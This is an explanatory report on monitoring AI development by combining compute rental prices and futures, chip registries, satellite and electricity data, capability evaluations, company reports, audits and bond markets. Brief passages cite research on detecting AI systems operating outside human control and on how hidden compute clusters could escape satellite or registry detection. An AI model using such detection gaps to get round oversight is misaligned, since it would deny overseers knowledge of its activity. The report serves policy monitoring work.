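# Monitoring AI development by combining market data, capability evaluations, chip and energy data, company reports and audits

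## What is plural monitoring of AI, and what is it meant to find out?

Plural monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means tracking AI development with several kinds of evidence from different sources, so that an analyst can check each against the others. Governments and researchers want to know what the most advanced AI systems can do, who is building them and how fast they are changing. A small number of companies hold most of this information, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

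This report groups the usable traces into six inputs. Market data covers the prices of computing power, of shares and bonds in companies that depend on AI, and of contracts on forecasting markets. Trading figures (prices, volumes, positions, forward curves) are called market telemetry when an analyst uses them as a sign of what is happening in AI, whereas GPU telemetry means readings from a chip's own counters. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks. A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Electricity data covers the power that data centres draw. Company reports are what developers, chipmakers and cloud firms state about themselves, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. In a technical audit, outsiders with access to a developer's models, records or staff check the developer's claims.

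All six exist in some form, but a system that combines them is still a proposal. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how open sources might reveal AI systems operating outside human control, and found no single institution that integrates the relevant intelligence disciplines even for that one purpose. There are designs for broader systems, such as the two-layer early-warning scheme in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026).

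### Compute, training and inference

Much of the evidence concerns compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both take place on clusters, which are sets of AI chips networked to work on one task. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia processor.

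People count training compute in total FLOP and chip speed in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. They are related by a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

The European Union's AI Act sets a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, a cluster of 10,000 chips reaches that threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days, while a cluster of 1,000 needs nearly four months. A registry would show the number of chips, and the chip type limits their speed. Neither shows how long the chips were used for training, since the owner might have used the same 10,000 chips for inference during those twelve days.

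### How compute became the favoured thing to watch

The proposal that governments do this kind of work systematically predates the present AI boom. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) criticised governments for learning about AI by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard, when the field was constantly publishing usable data. They distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. They wanted governments to track test scores and also the inputs to AI development (computing costs, data, talent and funding), because changes in the inputs may give earlier warning than finished products do.

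They also suggested combining sources on a modest scale, for example by tracking scores on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures for testing image recognition, alongside scores on deliberately harder variants of it. Comparing the two would show whether robustness was improving as fast as raw performance.

One part of the proposal is outdated. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark imagined that governments would examine commercially available systems and seek no more access to company information than an ordinary customer gets. That limit would exclude unreleased models that developers use internally, as well as most of what auditors do.

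By 2024 attention had moved to the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons for this focus. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of power. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and it is quantifiable. Its supply chain is also very concentrated, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. They also rated the other ingredients of AI on these properties. They rated data and algorithms low on detectability, talent low on quantifiability, and the trained model, which is what most people care about, low on both.

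Compute also seemed to be a good guide to capability. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and general performance had improved fairly predictably with it. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Identifying them requires the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which clearly reduces those customers' privacy.

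Plural monitoring is part of a wider activity that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls "ecosystem monitoring", the study of how AI development, its applications and its effects evolve. The paper lists four problem areas under this heading: clarifying risks, predicting developments and impacts, assessing environmental effects, and mapping supply chains. It treats assessment of models, access to them and verification of claims as separate categories. Plural monitoring involves all three, since an evaluation is a form of assessment, an audit depends on access, and comparing one input with another is a way of verifying both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes methods for ecosystem monitoring, among them cloud and hardware monitoring.

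Compute is still the easiest ingredient of AI to count, but doubts have since grown about using it as a stand-in for capability or risk. Reuel and colleagues pointed out that smaller models with targeted training can outperform larger ones, and that there is no agreement on which auxiliary computations to include in the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that a developer could claim to have spread its compute over several models, or to have wasted much of it. The same paper notes that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, needs fewer exchanges between machines, which makes it easier to divide the work among scattered sites.

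### Five questions for a monitor

Capability evaluations give the most direct evidence of how capable the best models are, provided the testers have access to those models. For systems already on the market, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also mentions economic impact and the state of automation as rough indicators. For a secret project, its fallback is human sources: spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews.

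Who could train such a model depends more on chips and money. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But most users of AI chips rent them from a cloud provider, so a registry of chip owners would list the provider, while the users appear in the provider's own records.

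It is harder to find out whether an undeclared project exists. Evaluations can't help, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists. Physical signs can help, depending on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection by satellite images, which relies mainly on spotting cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the installation fits in a twelve-metre container. One image classifier they cite found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, though four is a small sample. These results assume that the operator is not hiding anything. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites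 with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

To find out whether AI progress is speeding up, monitors need to repeat the same measurement under the same conditions. One suspected cause of acceleration is AI doing AI research, and the best evidence for that is in company accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how a developer divides its compute between training, experiments, internal inference (its own coding and research agents, for example) and service to customers. A shift towards internal inference would suggest that AI is doing more of the research. Companies probably already have these figures for cost control. Outsiders can estimate them from spending, but not precisely enough to detect the shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes adding standard indicators of this kind, and summaries of developers'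 own risk evaluations, to the trend data that Epoch AI publishes.

Monitoring is also meant to find out whether safeguards work, that is, whether the measures intended to stop a model from doing harm or people from misusing it are effective. Chip counts, power readings and prices are almost no help with this. Testers can try to break a safeguard, and auditors can establish whether the version tested is the one customers use. A company's claim that its safeguards are adequate should be tested in these ways.

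The table compares the inputs. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that an input captures at all, and lag is the time between an event and its appearance in the data. The lags are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Input | Direct observation | Left to inference | Typical lag | Coverage | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market data | Prices, volumes, positions | Why a price moved, and what traders know about AI | Minutes to days | Whatever trades; a company's use of its own chips has no market price | Exchanges, brokers, data vendors |
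| Capability evaluations | Scores on set tasks under set conditions | Ability outside the test, or ability that the test failed to bring out | Weeks to months | Models that testers can reach | Developers and testing bodies |
| Chip and cluster registries | Number, type, owner and site of chips | What the chips are computing, and for whom | Weeks to months | Partial; public estimates fill in for a global registry | Chipmakers, cloud firms, chip owners |
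| Electricity data | Power drawn at a site | Whether the load is AI, and whether it is training or inference | Seconds for the utility, months for published statistics | Best for large sites; a 100-kilowatt load is lost among millions of ordinary customers | Utilities and grid operators |
| Company reports | What the company states about spending, sales, tests and incidents | Whether the statements are true and complete | About a quarter for accounts, irregular for the rest | Companies with a duty or a wish to report | The companies |
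| Technical audits | The models, records and staff that the auditor reached | Everything outside the agreed scope | Months | Developers that grant access | The developer, on terms agreed with the auditor |

Some of the inputs in the column of direct observations are less direct than they appear. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts Nvidia's market share above 80% and concludes that its pricing decisions largely determine what chips cost, so a price rise may reflect one seller's policy as much as demand for compute. At data centres, observers see buildings and cooling plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find sites through announcements, news and social media, study them in satellite images and permits, and then use models to estimate power capacity, compute and cost.

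Coverage figures also go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI launched its data-centre database in 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the database's 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten still used the 15% figure in July 2026. By September, the database covered an estimated 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

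### Complementing and checking

One reason to monitor AI with more than one input is that inputs can complement each other by covering different facts. For example, a registry entry shows that a company holds 20,000 chips, and an evaluation shows what its latest model can do. Adding a complementary input widens coverage but does not make the existing figures more reliable, because the inputs cannot be used to check each other.

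Analysts can check a figure from one source by comparing it with evidence from another. Suppose the registry entry lists 20,000 H100 chips at one site. Sastry and colleagues calculate that such a cluster should draw a little over 25 MW before networking, storage and cooling, based on 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine. If the electricity meter shows 12 MW, some chips are idle or missing, or the registry is wrong. If it shows 60 MW, something else is running there. The analyst cannot determine the cause from the meter reading alone, but can see that there is a discrepancy to explain. Reconciliation is the work of finding out whether figures from different inputs can all be true together and accounting for any gap.

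Checking one source against another is useful only to the extent that the sources are independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as a layer of independent verification because permits and company publications are not enough by themselves, and the images do not depend on what companies say. Chip totals are harder to check independently. Epoch AI's database of chip sales relies on financial reports and analyst estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Comparing those totals with chipmakers' reported revenue therefore mostly compares the revenue with itself, and an error in the accounts would affect both figures. This is called common-source error, and agreement between inputs does not reveal it. Methods for combining sources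 need to allow for it when assigning a probability to a conclusion.

Work on international agreements has developed this distinction furthest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so the others provide additional checks. Several of the technical layers still need substantial research, and the paper treats satellite images and open sources only as supplements. It also separates confirming that declared uses of compute are what the declarer claims from confirming that there are no undeclared uses.

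An ordinary check needs a claim to test, but a hidden cluster has no declared chip count to compare with electricity data. Monitors must instead compare worldwide chip production with known holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten subtract the 15.7 million chips with a known owner from the 20.2 million produced, which leaves about 4.5 million. Of these, 1.12 million are attributed to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknowns. The two researchers expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound depends on the accuracy of the production total. If that total also comes from financial reports and analyst estimates, chips missing from those sources are missing from the remainder too.

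## What do the prices and trading of computing power reveal?

The rental price of chips bears more directly on AI than any other market price. Share and bond prices depend on many other things. Several firms now publish daily indexes of chip rents, and exchanges want to list futures on them, which are contracts that fix a price today for a later date. A rental index gives some idea of what AI users are paying for compute now, and futures would indicate what traders expect them to pay over the next few years. But the largest deals are private, so an index may leave out the companies that a monitor most wants to follow.

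### How sellers rent out compute

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual unit of rental is the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes how data-centre operators buy servers full of GPUs and rent them out for a fixed period, often several years. The biggest operators are the hyperscalers, cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, followed by the neoclouds, independent providers such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and then hundreds of smaller firms.

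Customers can rent computing power in several ways. On-demand customers pay the provider's current hourly rate and can stop at any time. Some providers also rent out spare capacity at a fluctuating spot rate, often keeping the right to take it back. (In futures trading, "spot price" has a wider meaning, the price of anything for immediate use.) Customers who reserve capacity book a set number of chips for months or years at an agreed rate. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists on-demand rental and terms from one month to five years.

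The largest buyers are hyperscalers and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They negotiate long-term contracts worth tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, on terms that smaller firms can't get. Many smaller firms find second-hand capacity through informal brokers, some of whom advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission believes that private agreements between two parties account for most of the money spent on computing power. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), it calls this a preliminary understanding and asks the industry for figures.

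### Building a rental index

A firm builds a price index by collecting rental prices for one type of chip, adjusting them for differences in equipment and terms, discarding those it considers unreliable and averaging the rest in dollars per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted mean of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, which analysts supplement with surveys of contract prices. The weighting is meant to keep the index from jumping just because its mix of sources has changed.

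Index-makers also need rules for bad or missing data. The CF Benchmarks (2026) rulebook for its H100 index covers stale quotes, outliers, the minimum number of contributors and expert judgement. Such rules affect what a monitor can learn from the index. If the index-maker carries an old quote forward, the index stays flat after the market has moved. A filter that removes extreme prices catches typing errors, but it may also remove the first real prices in a sudden shortage.

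Exchanges have chosen indexes from three firms for futures, and the firms collect different prices. Silicon Data launched its H100 index in May 2025. Silicon Data (2025) said the index drew on 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and standardised many H100 configurations to make them comparable. *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI* reported more than 30 sources at the launch, while Newcomer, which covers start-ups, later reported about 100. FX News Group's *CME Group, Silicon Data collaborate to launch compute futures* describes the firm's indexes as benchmarks for on-demand rates.

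Ornn, a start-up that also brokers GPU capacity, says its compute index uses only completed trades. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports the companies' claim that no earlier compute index did this. *Investing in Ornn*, by a16z crypto, the start-up's lead investor, contrasts the method with copying list prices from websites.

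Compute Desk (2026) says it builds its indexes from verified private transactions for bulk, reserved capacity. Its partner gave a different account the same day. Perpetuals.com (2026) wrote in *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* that the indexes estimate the American rate for one year of reserved capacity by combining verified transactions with prices that neoclouds publish. Both descriptions may be true of different parts of the calculation, but anyone relying on the indexes needs to know how much they depend on published prices, since a provider can change those without selling anything.

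| | Silicon Data | Ornn | Compute Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices collected | Rental prices from about 100 sources | Completed trades | Private bulk deals, with published neocloud prices according to its partner |
| Rental measured | On-demand | Mainly spot | One year, reserved |
| Main weakness as a signal | Includes little of the large private contracts | Few trades on some days may mean large swings | Slower to react, because the price covers a year |
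| Exchange with plans for futures | CME Group | Intercontinental Exchange | Nodal Exchange |

The choice of index can change what an analyst reports. An unofficial online guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, describes a chart that compared two indexes of H100 rental prices in May 2026. Silicon Data's index rose gently to $2.64 an hour, while Ornn's climbed to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63. An analyst following only Ornn's index would have reported a price shock and a crash that didn't appear in Silicon Data's. The guide clearly prefers Silicon Data and relies on a chart from social media, so it isn't enough to establish which index was right. The near-identical final prices don't confirm either index, because both firms may have taken prices from the same neoclouds.

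### The CME contract and a worked hedge

CME Group, which runs several of the largest American futures exchanges, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out one contract for the Nvidia H100 and one for the newer B200, each settling against the matching Silicon Data index. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. CME plans to list monthly contracts for 36 consecutive months at a time, and trading in each contract stops on the last business day of its month.

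The contracts are settled in cash, without any delivery of computing power. One side pays the other the difference between the price they agreed and the final index price. A one-cent change in the price per GPU-hour changes the value of each contract by $7.30.

Suppose an AI company expects to rent 20,000 H100s for three months next year but has not yet booked them. To protect itself against rising rents, it buys 20,000 futures contracts for each month, or 60,000 in all, covering 43.8 million GPU-hours. An exact hedge for January to March would take about 59,200 contracts, because that quarter has slightly fewer hours than three average months. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, cites Silicon Data's figure of $2.77 an hour for the H100. If the futures were also priced at $2.77, the 60,000 contracts would be worth about $121 million.

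If rents then rise by 50 cents, the company pays $21.9 million more to rent its chips and gains $21.9 million on its futures. If rents fall by 50 cents, it saves that amount on the chips and loses it on the futures. Either way, it pays about $2.77 an hour, as intended.

The hedge works only if the company's own rent moves with the index. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that capacity varies by chip, location and contract terms, so a hedge can fail to cover a company's actual costs. If the on-demand index rises by 50 cents but the rent on the reserved cluster the company needs rises by 80, the uncovered 30 cents costs the company $13.1 million. For the same reason, a monitor would be wrong to read the index as the price of frontier training compute.

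### What position reports would show

An American futures market would also produce records of who holds which contracts. These could be more useful to a monitor than the price, because a price doesn't identify anyone.

National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* lists the firms that report under the relevant parts of the CFTC's rules: exchanges, brokers, clearing members (the firms that guarantee trades at the clearing house) and foreign brokers. The article is about event contracts, but the same parts also cover ordinary futures. Brokers and clearing members report each account whose position reaches a threshold, along with information about who owns and controls the account. The threshold can be small, such as the 25 contracts that The Paypers' *Binance.US perps clear first CFTC step* gives for a proposed bitcoin product. If compute futures had the same threshold,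 a company hedging 25 chips for one month would appear in the reports.

The CFTC would therefore learn the name of the company in the worked example, the size of its position and the months it had chosen. It could then estimate how much computing the company might be planning. If 20,000 H100s each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for three months, they would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European Union's training threshold. But the regulator could not tell from the position whether the company meant to train a model, serve customers or bet on the price. A company could also buy its protection from a bank, in which case the futures would be in the bank's name.

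The public would see much less. Exchanges publish trading volumes and open interest, which is the number of contracts outstanding. The CFTC's weekly Commitments of Traders report adds up large positions by class of trader, without naming anyone. It covers only markets in which at least 20 traders hold reportable positions, which a new compute market might not have. Outsiders might see open interest jump by 60,000 contracts but be unable to tell whether an AI developer or a hedge fund had taken the positions.

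Futures data would miss some of the trade in computing power. A developer that has fixed its rent in a five-year contract has no reason to buy futures. The data would also miss private derivatives, such as those of Luxor, a start-up that pays chip operators the difference when the spot price falls below an agreed level and collects the difference when the price is higher. Hindustan Times puts that business in the tens of millions of dollars, which is small compared with the deals that large developers sign.

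### Why the futures price can drift away from today's rent

Gold futures contain little news about the future. If gold costs $4,000 an ounce, a year's interest is 4% and storage costs $10, then the one-year futures price should be about $4,170:

futures price = spot price × (1 + interest rate) + cost of storage

If the futures trade at $4,300, a dealer can borrow money, buy gold, store it for the year and deliver it against the contract, for a safe profit of $130. This trading pushes the two prices back together. If the futures are too cheap, people who own gold can sell it now and buy it back through the contract.

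No dealer can do this with compute. An hour that a GPU spends idle in December is lost, and nobody can deliver it in March. The CFTC compares compute with electricity, which users also have to consume as producers generate it, and Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes the likeness to power contracts. Without storage, the relation is much looser:

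futures price = expected spot price at that date + risk premium

The risk premium is the amount one side gives up for certainty, and it can be positive or negative. If cloud providers are more eager to lock in their income than AI companies are to lock in their costs, futures will trade below the price people expect.

Trading would still keep some prices close together. A firm that rents chips for a year could sublet them month by month, if its contract allows, so the total price of twelve monthly futures should stay fairly close to the one-year rent. But this links futures only to other long-term prices, so they can still move away from today's spot price.

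Prices for the next 36 months, which traders call a forward curve, would be useful for monitoring because they would contain information that is absent from today's rent. CME Group (2026) advertises its contracts as a way to gauge future AI spending. The CFTC also expects futures to reveal information about the future of the AI economy, citing a 2026 paper by Federico Bandi. But each contract tracks only one chip model. If H100 futures for 2029 were very cheap, traders might expect demand for AI to collapse, or they might expect few people to want a seven-year-old chip.

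### More supply or less demand?

The H100's rental price shows that even a large price change can be hard to interpret. Al Bayan reports that the hourly rent jumped to $8 in early 2024 and fell below $2 in late 2025. It had risen to about $2.63 by May 2026, and later reached the $2.77 in the worked example. These figures probably don't come from one consistent series, because Silicon Data's index did not exist before May 2025. But the fall to less than a quarter of the peak is too large for differences in method to explain, at least if the $8 price was typical, not extreme.

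Did AI companies want fewer chips in 2025, or had Nvidia made more of them? A simple model shows why the price can't settle it. Let buyers want A/P GPU-hours at a price P, where A measures the strength of demand, and let B be the number of GPU-hours on offer, which is fixed in the short run. The price settles where the two are equal:

A / P = B, so P = A / B

The price alone therefore reveals the ratio of demand to supply, but not the level of either. The table gives three histories in which the price falls from $8 to $2.

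| Demand (A) | Supply (B) | Price | GPU-hours rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Four times as large | $8 to $2 | Four times as many |
| A quarter as large | Unchanged | $8 to $2 | Unchanged |
| Twice as large | Eight times as large | $8 to $2 | Eight times as many |

The second row describes an AI industry that is collapsing, and the third row describes one that is growing very fast. Only the last column distinguishes the two. In reality, providers also leave some chips idle when demand is weak, so the share of chips in paid use would also help an analyst tell them apart.

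The useful quantity data are the number of chips installed, the GPU-hours that customers rent under each kind of contract, and the capacity that buyers have committed to but not yet used. Chip shipments give a rough figure for the number installed, but there is no good public data series for the other two. The CFTC asks respondents to state the volume and the number of parties for each type of rental, which suggests that it lacks the numbers too. It also cites Bandi's estimate that the compute installed by the end of 2025 provided services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. When the size of the whole market is uncertain by a factor of three, it is hard to rule out competing explanations of its price.

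More supply is the likelier main cause of the 2024–25 price drop. Al Bayan attributes the $8 peak to a bottleneck in chip production, and that bottleneck eased. Newer chips also lower the rent of older ones, even if total demand for compute is rising.

Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology markets, reports that the B200's rent on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. He connects such jumps with the release of new AI models, and says that every major release since September 2025 came before a jump or coincided with one. This is weak evidence of a connection, because developers were releasing models so often that most jumps would have closely followed a release by chance, and Tunguz does not count the releases that were not followed by a jump. A delay in B200 deliveries could also have caused the rise.

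### Capacity that the indexes miss

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much AI computing has a price that an index-maker can collect. Google's use of its own chips has no rental price, and the price in a developer's ten-year contract with a cloud company is private. An on-demand index mostly records what start-ups and researchers pay for smaller amounts of computing. Frontier developers, whose training runs monitors most want to track, do most of their work on their own machines or under private contracts.

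Compute Desk's method should capture more of the large deals if sellers and buyers share their contracts with it. The company says most compute is traded in the bulk, reserved form it measures, but it is describing its own product. The deals it collects are probably those of neoclouds and their ordinary customers, and there is no sign that they include the hundred-billion-dollar contracts.

The on-demand price may still react to what the big developers do. When a developer reserves a neocloud's next 50,000 chips, other customers have fewer left to rent, and the hourly rate goes up. Because the on-demand market is comparatively small, even a modest change in the developer's plans could move the price a great deal. A price jump might then be a sign of activity at the frontier, but it could equally come from a fire at one data centre or a popular new video app, and the index alone isn't enough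 to tell which. A secret project on chips that its owner bought years ago would not affect rental prices.

### The regulator's doubts, and how to move an index

The CFTC published its request for comment in August 2026. Willkie's *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026), another law firm's summary, stresses that the request gathers information and proposes no new rules. The request describes compute markets as fragmented, with prices that form mainly in opaque private deals and vary widely between providers, regions and contracts. It also raises concerns that dominant companies may have enough power over prices to manipulate them or to favour some customers, and that the industry has not agreed on a standard unit.

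American law forbids exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. A cash-settled contract needs a reliable, public and timely settlement price and a liquid underlying market. The CFTC therefore asks whether it should permit a contract that depends on data it may be unable to observe or verify. It also describes how a provider might distort an index by changing the rates it posts, moving capacity onto or off a marketplace that the index-maker watches, or making or refusing trades during the hours that count toward the index.

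Manipulating the index could be profitable. A trader with 20,000 contracts for one month gains $146,000 for every cent the index rises, or $1.46 million for a ten-cent rise. Renting 1,000 GPUs for a day at a dollar an hour above the market rate costs an extra $24,000. Whether a purchase this small would move the index depends on the index's weights and its rule for outliers, but the trader can afford to repeat it many times.

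People in the industry disagree about how serious this is, mostly in line with their interests. *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that Compute Desk's chief executive, Andrawes Bahou, told the CFTC that somebody will very probably manipulate indexes of on-demand rentals, because the samples are small and the markets thin. Bahou's competitors produce such indexes, but Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School with no evident stake, raised a similar problem. He said that related companies in an illiquid market can trade with each other to give an impression of demand.

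GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, who considers Silicon Data's indexes robust and hard to manipulate. He says they use prices from many neoclouds rather than relying on a few hyperscalers. DRW has invested in Silicon Data and intends to trade the CME contracts. Wilson also co-founded Compute Exchange, a marketplace whose prices go into the index and whose chief executive, Carmen Li, also runs Silicon Data. These overlapping roles don't show that anyone has distorted the index, but the CFTC does ask whether those best placed to influence a price also supply its data.

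A monitor, like the regulator, has an interest in an index that is free of manipulation. The monitor also has to take extra care because companies would have a new motive to influence rental prices if officials began to act on those prices.

### Where the futures stand

CME planned to start trading AI computing power futures on 5 October 2026, subject to review, but did not launch them on that date. On 21 September the CFTC told the exchange that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to an earlier report, 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026).

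The CFTC asked for another 60 days beyond the November deadline, and CME agreed in a letter of 4 November, according to 金融界, which cites documents obtained by The Information. CME's condition was that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract in the meantime. The extended review runs to 8 January 2027, and by early December the CFTC had neither approved nor rejected the contracts. It was planning more meetings with the firms that make the indexes. It also had to consider more than 100 responses to its request, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

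CME's wish to hold back its rivals goes back to at least August. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had objected that month to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. Intercontinental Exchange, with Ornn's index, and Nodal Exchange, with Compute Desk's, are also waiting.

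On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk and Perpetuals.com announced that four compute futures had begun trading on a venue that PM MTF Ltd runs under European Union rules and the supervision of the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission. The contracts cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips, settle in cash in US dollars and expire quarterly. Only professional traders admitted as members of the venue can trade them. The companies call this the first compute futures market on an EU-regulated venue, though Architect Financial Technologies was already offering compute futures from Bermuda in October.

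The announcements come from companies that hope to profit from the market, and they give no trading volume or open interest. Perpetuals.com receives a share of the venue's trading fees above a threshold and says it has earned none from compute futures so far, which is unsurprising on the day of a launch. But an exchange can publish a futures price every day even when hardly anyone is trading, in which case the price reflects the opinion of a few dealers. An analyst would need to know how many of the European contracts are traded before using them to judge what the market expects of AI.

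## What do stock, bond and forecasting markets reveal about AI progress?

GPU rental prices mostly reflect current demand. Share and long-term bond prices depend on what investors expect over decades, so they could contain a forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy. But they also respond to inflation, wars and central banks, which makes the effect of expectations about AI hard to isolate. Economists have tried to isolate it using the level of interest rates and how rates change when developers release new models.

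### Why both growth and extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon. They define transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. Either way, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay higher interest.

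In its simplest form, the relation is:

real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth + yearly risk of catastrophe

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting a year. Expected growth is how much people expect consumption to grow each year. Risk aversion measures how quickly people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If it equals 1, someone with twice the income values an extra dollar half as much. A catastrophe here means an event, such as human extinction, after which savings are useless to everyone.

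Suppose impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of catastrophe. The real interest rate is then 3%. If people become certain that growth will be 30%, the rate rises to 31%. If growth stays at 2% but the risk of extinction is 5% a year, the rate is 8%.

To account for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues also ran their model with probabilities in the forum post that preceded their paper. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 2.8% without transformative AI and 5.9% with a 45% chance of it by 2043. The second figure assumed a 15% chance that such AI, if it came, would kill everyone. When they changed the 15% to zero or 100%, the rate stayed between 5.8% and 6.3%. A monitor could therefore infer from a very high rate that investors expected a huge change, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

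Actual rates are much lower than these scenarios imply. The American 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% by 31 March 2026, when Halperin was interviewed for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called 2.75% the highest rate in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks investors are not confidently expecting 30% growth in the next decade or two, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expected 5%.

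Interest rates also move too much for other reasons to reveal a modest probability of transformative AI. In the model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises rates by only half a percentage point. The actual 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth. But none of these countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so the model has to extrapolate far beyond the observed growth rates. The evidence on extinction is even more indirect, because it comes from studies of individuals, such as one in Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment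 raised their life expectancy.

### How bonds moved around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in interest rates rather than their level. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the launch of ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. It tracks the yields around each date of US Treasury bonds with maturities of one to thirty years and of inflation-protected Treasuries with maturities of two to twenty years. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it matures, so it falls when the bond's price rises.

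Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted at least six weeks after it. To check whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme would have a probability of about 4% in a window of 15 trading days either side, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. In a window of 30 days either side, the probability was 13%, above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance.

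They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. For 17 of them, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release, which suggests that the news was better than forecasters had expected. The fall in yields was concentrated around these 17 releases, where it was statistically significant in both windows. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13, for which the forecast moved later.

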